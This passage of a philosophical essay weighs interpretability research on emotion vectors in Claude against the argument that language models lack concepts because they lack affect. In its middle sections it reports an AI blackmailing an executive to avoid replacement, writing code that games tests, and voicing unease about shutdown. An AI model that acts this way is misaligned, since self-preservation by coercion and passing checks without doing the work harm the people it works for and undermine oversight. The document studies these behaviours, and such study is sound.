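The argument against conceptual thought in language models also depends on its second premise, that the models have no affective life. Researchers can currently test this premise only in its functional sense, by looking for internal states that influence behavior the way emotions would. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

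### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as someone finding their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, so a story about fear had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought.

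The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activity at each layer, starting at the 50th token, by which point a story's emotion should be apparent. They computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting one average from another:

v(afraid) = average activity for "afraid" stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. To remove other irrelevant differences, the researchers recorded Claude's activity on unemotional conversations, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those directions from each vector. They could then measure how far Claude's activity at any point in any text lay in the "afraid" direction.

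The researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents, because Claude had written the stories and the vectors might have reflected only its habits of storytelling. Each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors were also active when nobody named an emotion. The "sad" vector became active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning, and the "afraid" vector when a user wrote that someone was breaking in and their phone was almost dead.

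Similar emotions had similar vectors, with grief close to sadness and anxiety close to fear. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. Their order on this scale correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 for the 45 emotions that an earlier study of people also covered. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meaning might show the same structure.

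### Changing only the dose

A message about a burglar contains words that often occur near words for fear, so a vector could respond to those words without representing danger. To test for this, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varied only the dose from safe to dangerous, and measured Claude's internal activity just before it replied. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

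In a second version, the user says they feel great, have taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and would like help getting more. In Claude's early layers, the two numbers made no systematic difference to the emotion vectors. In later layers, where Claude had combined the number with the rest of the sentence, "terrified" was more active for the larger dose. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the emotion they expressed can't explain the difference. It depended on what 8,000 mg does to a person, which the user doesn't mention.

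One would expect this if Claude used a concept of fear, since a frightening situation is one that threatens harm, whether or not anyone in it is frightened. One would also expect it if Claude had a state that worked like fear. A paramedic who hears the same message might be alarmed, or might calmly judge that the caller is in danger, and either response would depend on the dose.

### What Claude prefers and what it does

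Emotions affect what people want, so the researchers tested whether the vectors affect Claude's preferences. They described 64 activities, including being trusted with something important, putting data into tables, and helping someone defraud elderly people. They then asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, which takes 4,032 questions.

From the answers they computed an Elo score for each activity. Chess players have ratings of this kind, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Here, an activity "wins" when Claude chooses it. On the scale that chess uses, the probability that Claude chooses activity A over activity B is:

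P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583.

The researchers also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity, and measured the vectors while it read the description. Across the 64 activities, the correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test whether the vectors influence preferences, they steered Claude with a vector while it read only half of the descriptions. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the chess scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the rise and about 15% after the fall. Across the 35 vectors used for steering, the more strongly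 a vector had correlated with high scores in the first experiment, the more steering with it raised the scores (a correlation of 0.85).

These are only stated preferences, since Claude never had to do what it chose. Steering may also have changed how Claude understood an activity. With "hostile" added, it might have understood putting data into tables as something unpleasant.

Neither problem affects an experiment in which Claude had to act. Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, who learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of the runs. Goldenberg and Gross report that this rose to 72% when the researchers increased "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.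 The released version rarely attempts blackmail in this scenario, apparently because it often recognizes it as a test.

Other vectors also had effects that resemble those of emotions. A moderate increase in "angry" led to more blackmail, but with a large increase Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, much as a less nervous person might hesitate less.

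In another experiment, Claude had to write programs to meet impossible requirements. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made it more likely to write a program that passed the tests without solving the problem, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. In those cases, the vector can't have worked just by making desperate words more likely, because the reasoning contained none.

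### Writing about fear and being afraid

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, but they don't claim that it feels anything. They also describe their results as evidence that models "represent emotion concepts", and these representations might not be emotions. A novelist can think about a character's desperation, and use it to decide what the character does, without being desperate.

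Several findings fit this comparison. Claude uses the same vectors for itself, users and fictional characters. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became very active when Claude read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret, and only later when Claude reasoned about Alex's own situation. The researchers looked for vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversations, and found none. They also point out that the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, though nobody would conclude from a "hungry" vector that Claude was hungry.

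But Claude does whatever the Assistant decides to do, whereas a novelist's character can't send emails from the novelist's account. Anthropic therefore compares Claude to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how the actor behaves. The vectors also distinguish the Assistant's reaction from the user's emotion, even though no vector belongs to the Assistant alone. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone from the message itself, such as one from a cheerful user who planned to drive all night without sleep. The vectors just before Claude's reply predicted its emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the vectors at the end of the user's message.

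How long a state lasts might help distinguish an emotion from a thought about one. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so the "afraid" vector may be active during one sentence of a story and inactive during the next.

The researchers also searched for a more lasting state. They created dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. The probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little discernible emotion, so the probe was probably detecting quirks of the artificial dialogues. The researchers therefore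 found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the Assistant, though their methods might have missed one.

### What else an emotion would have to do

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, Adrian de Wynter trained a simple neural network inside a video game to show how easily people can read human qualities into a system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), claims about such qualities need explicit criteria for measuring them. Goldenberg and Gross provide criteria for emotion. They hold that an emotion must involve flexibly interpreting a situation and reorganizing how the system processes information, but that it requires neither a body nor conscious feeling.

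Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the first function. Claude does assess what a situation means emotionally, as the dose experiment shows. But the same event may frighten one person and excite another, and instances of fear differ in the brain. Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no region consistently and specifically active for any one emotion. Goldenberg and Gross argue that a single, consistent "afraid" vector looks more like a learned representation of what "afraid" means than an emotion that forms anew each time.

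This objection is weaker than it seems. Each emotion's vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the researchers' method would produce a single vector for each emotion even if every instance were different. The vector is also a pattern spread across the neurons of a layer, so it isn't comparable to a brain region reserved for fear. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a Stanford neuroscience group's account of the study, calls it debatable whether emotional processing in a language model can teach us anything about brains. If so, one should also be cautious about using findings on brains to decide whether a model has emotional states.

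Goldenberg and Gross's objection about the second function is more serious. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, they remember frightening things more easily, and they become readier to flee. Goldenberg and Gross consider these changes part of fear itself and think they last through the episode. In Claude they find only that an emotion vector changes what the model writes, as any other feature of the context does, while each run of the network has the same fixed structure.

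The fixed structure doesn't rule out changes in attention, because a model's attention weights depend on what the text says. A state like fear could in principle shift them toward signs of danger. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that while a small Llama model wrote its reply, emotional words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. But this measures how much attention the user's emotional words attract, and a frightened person also notices threats that nobody has described in emotional terms. A better test would be to steer a model with "afraid" and see whether it drew more heavily on any mention of danger.

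A model also can't speed up the computation for each token, but it can write less before it acts. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active while Claude wrote long passages rechecking its answers, but they didn't report whether the vectors caused the rechecking. If the "desperate" vector made Claude stop checking sooner and the "unsettled" vector made it check for longer, that would be something like a change in how quickly it decides.

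The evidence about motivation is better. "Desperate" made both blackmail and cheating at programming more likely, although the two have little in common except that a desperate person might do either. Goldenberg and Gross could reply that this is still only a change in output. But people's motivation also shows in what they do, so a broad enough change in what a system is inclined to do should at some point count as a change in motivation.

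### Looking back instead of staying afraid

Persistence is harder to assess because attention lets a language model retrieve what it computed at earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may not need a lasting emotional state, since it can retrieve an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant. For example, when a text described one person as calm and another as upset, a later "her" reactivated the vector for the emotion of the person it referred to.

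Repeated retrieval could look much like a lasting emotion. During one of the impossible programming tasks, "desperate" began low, rose after each failed attempt, was highest when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the program passed the tests. Goldenberg and Gross expect an emotion to follow roughly this time course, lasting longer than a reflex and shorter than a mood. It would be unreasonable to dismiss this pattern only because Claude may have reconstructed the state at every token.

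However, people's emotions also affect how they act in unrelated situations. Someone who has narrowly avoided a car accident may be jumpy for the next hour while answering emails. If Claude retrieves an emotion only when the emotion helps predict the next words, it would lack this carry-over. In one experiment, users said their ten-year marriage was going either well or badly, then used identical words to describe the anniversary party they were planning. Claude's late layers still differed between the two versions while it read about the party, most clearly in how active "happy" was just before the reply. But the state of a marriage is relevant to an anniversary party. A better test would give Claude a frightening message, then an unrelated task such as sorting a list of addresses, and check whether it did the task differently.

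So the study doesn't establish whether Claude has emotions by Goldenberg and Gross's standard. Nobody has yet looked in Claude for some of the changes they require, such as narrower attention. They say they would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotional representations reorganized its processing in several ways and the changes lasted.

### Whether emotion needs a body

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay called "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious" in *The Atlantic* on June 3, 2026. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness*, a critical reply, quotes its passages about emotion. Chiang holds that consciousness requires desires and emotions, and that "without a body, a computer program could have no desires or emotions". He says desperation, for example, is "inseparable from having stress hormones" flood the body. An LLM can describe what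 a conscientious character would do, but Chiang says this can't replace a conscience, which involves having felt sick with guilt.

If Chiang is right about desperation, Claude's "desperate" vector isn't desperation, whatever it makes Claude do. William James held a similar view of emotion, and both views fit how desperation feels to people. But Chiang's view is hard to reconcile with his claim that the necessary body could be "either physical or virtual". A virtual body contains no cortisol, though it could have a variable that rises under threat and changes how the program behaves. If that is enough for desperation, hormones matter because of what they do. Chiang would then have to explain why a variable inside a simulated body can produce an emotion while a pattern of activity inside a language model can't.

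In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein objects that Chiang gives no argument that wanting something requires a body. He compares emotion without hormones to flight without feathers, which is possible because bats do it. The comparison shows that there can be more than one way to do something found in nature, but bats still have wings to fly with, and Adelstein doesn't say what would take the place of hormones in a machine. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* accepts that Chiang may be right that experience needs a body, but calls the claim "at best plausible speculation".

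Other replies appeal to people who can't move or who have lost some bodily sensation. Ingram, in *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?*, mentions patients who can't move even an eyelid but turn out to have thoughts and emotions. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* describes a man who had lost light touch and the sense of his body's position below the neck. Neither case is good evidence against Chiang, because a person who can't move still has stress hormones, and the man could still feel pain, heat, cold and fatigue.

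The same reply cites a more relevant study, of six patients with damage to a brain area important for social emotions such as guilt and compassion. Such patients keep their general intelligence and knowledge of moral norms. In moral dilemmas, the six were unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but they judged other moral questions as other people do. So emotion seems to influence some moral judgments, as Chiang and the sentimentalists would expect, but people can know and apply many moral concepts with much less emotion than usual.

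### A concept of fear without fear

Chiang denies that Claude has emotions, as do Goldenberg and Gross for a different reason, but neither reason gives much support to the claim that Claude lacks concepts. Even if they are right that Claude's "afraid" vector isn't fear, the vector still responds to danger that Claude has to infer from a drug dose. Claude can also keep one person's emotion separate from another's, and when the text says "not feeling" an emotion, a vector that responds to the phrase "feeling" it largely drops out by the late layers. These abilities are much of what inferential theories require for the concept FEAR, and on the critics' view Claude has them without ever having been afraid. Goldenberg and Gross themselves conclude that Claude "has learned to represent emotional concepts."

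This creates a problem for the argument that language models have no conceptual thought because they have no affective life. If Claude's vectors are functional emotions, the premise that language models have no affective life is false in the functional sense. If they are only emotion concepts, Claude is evidence against the premise that a thinker can't have concepts without an affective life. One of these concepts is FEAR, which we would expect to depend on emotion if any concept does. S.M., the woman who has felt almost no fear since losing her amygdala, couldn't provide this kind of evidence because she remembers being afraid as a child.

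A defender of the argument could reply that "affective life" means feeling, and that Claude's concept of fear isn't the one people have. On this view, Claude is like the second Mary, who has read everything about bereavement but has never felt an emotion. Claude knows when people are afraid and what they do next, but it couldn't recognize fear in itself. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that Claude has no concept of fear at all. Keeping that claim would take another argument, such as that the vector isn't about fear because nothing connects it to the world.

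The defender could also point out that Claude learned about fear from people who had felt it, since the vectors come largely from pretraining on human text, as Sofroniew and colleagues agree. But this shows at most that somebody must have had emotions before anyone could have concepts of them, not that every thinker with the concepts must have the emotions.

The case for GRIEF is less complete. "Grief-stricken" and "heartbroken" were among the 171 words, and adding the "sad" vector makes Claude more likely to write "grief" and "tears". But the most detailed experiments concerned fear, desperation, calm and anger. The researchers didn't test whether Claude's vector for grief would help it work out why the farmer in Aesop's fable could never be friends with the snake. Grief also depends on a history with the person who died, so finding a vector that responds to bereavement shows less about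 grief than the dose experiment shows about fear.

### Whether functional emotions put anything at stake

Haugeland held that understanding requires care, and enactivists trace all significance to sense-making. A functional emotion would satisfy them only if it were a way of caring about something. *Functional Emotion Without Character*, by the psychologist Marzieh Zare, accepts that language models have a limited kind of functional emotion but denies that this gives them anything at stake. Zare distinguishes three levels:

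| Level | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotion concepts that affect what it does | Current language models |
| 2 | Internal conditions that it must regulate to keep working, and that directly change its behavior | Robots built around drives such as maintaining their energy |
| 3 | The same, with a continuous history, lasting values and a model of itself | People |

At the first level, a system has learned from text which things are good or bad. At the second, some things are good or bad for the system itself. Emotions can form a character only at the third level, as when someone becomes braver by facing danger repeatedly. Shame also requires the third level, because it depends on having a past of one's own and a reputation to lose.

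Zare's criterion for the second level is whether the system can ignore the condition. A later sentence can contradict a sentence about a low battery, and new instructions can override it, but a robot with an empty battery stops regardless of its instructions. The condition can reach the system as text, as long as it limits what the system can do.

One of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples comes close to meeting this criterion. During a long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. A token limit can be a real constraint on a language model, which may be unable to finish its work after reaching it. But the change occurred when Claude wrote about its budget, and the same change might have occurred if the figure had been false. Zare proposes a test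 that would help distinguish a response to a real limit from a response to text about one. Researchers would impose a real limit on one model, such as a fixed number of tool uses, and only tell another model that it has such a limit. If the first model's planning changed in ways that the second's didn't, the first model would be responding to its own condition as well as to text about it.

Another result from the study suggests that the vectors reflect a model's training more than what is at stake for it. The researchers asked both the base model and the finished Claude how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running them. The "brooding" vector was much more active in the finished model, and the "cheerful" vector much less. The base model wrote that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the finished one wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence."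 Anthropic could withdraw either model, so the stakes were the same for both. The comparison isn't decisive, because people with the same illness also differ in how gloomy they are about it, but here the difference came from the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

Functional emotions of the kind found in Claude would therefore not satisfy Haugeland or most enactivists, because a vector that makes Claude act desperate doesn't show that Claude has anything to lose. But then these philosophers can't use the absence of emotion-like states as evidence that Claude lacks concepts. They have to argue directly that having concepts requires having something at stake, and Claude's handling of the Tylenol message is another case in which a system seems to use a concept well with nothing of its own at risk.

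Stakes may matter more for whether a thinker uses its concepts at all. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* quotes a medical article about patients who lost nearly all motivation because of disease in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. One was a 60-year-old professor who said he now did things only because he ought to, "without any liking or enthusiasm." In seven years of appointments he never started a conversation. He sat silently until the neurologist's first question, which he usually answered briefly and very appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He had acquired his concepts during a life full of interests, so his case doesn't show that someone could acquire them without caring about anything. But he could evidently still use them when asked a question, and a language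 model, too, normally does nothing until someone sends it a message.
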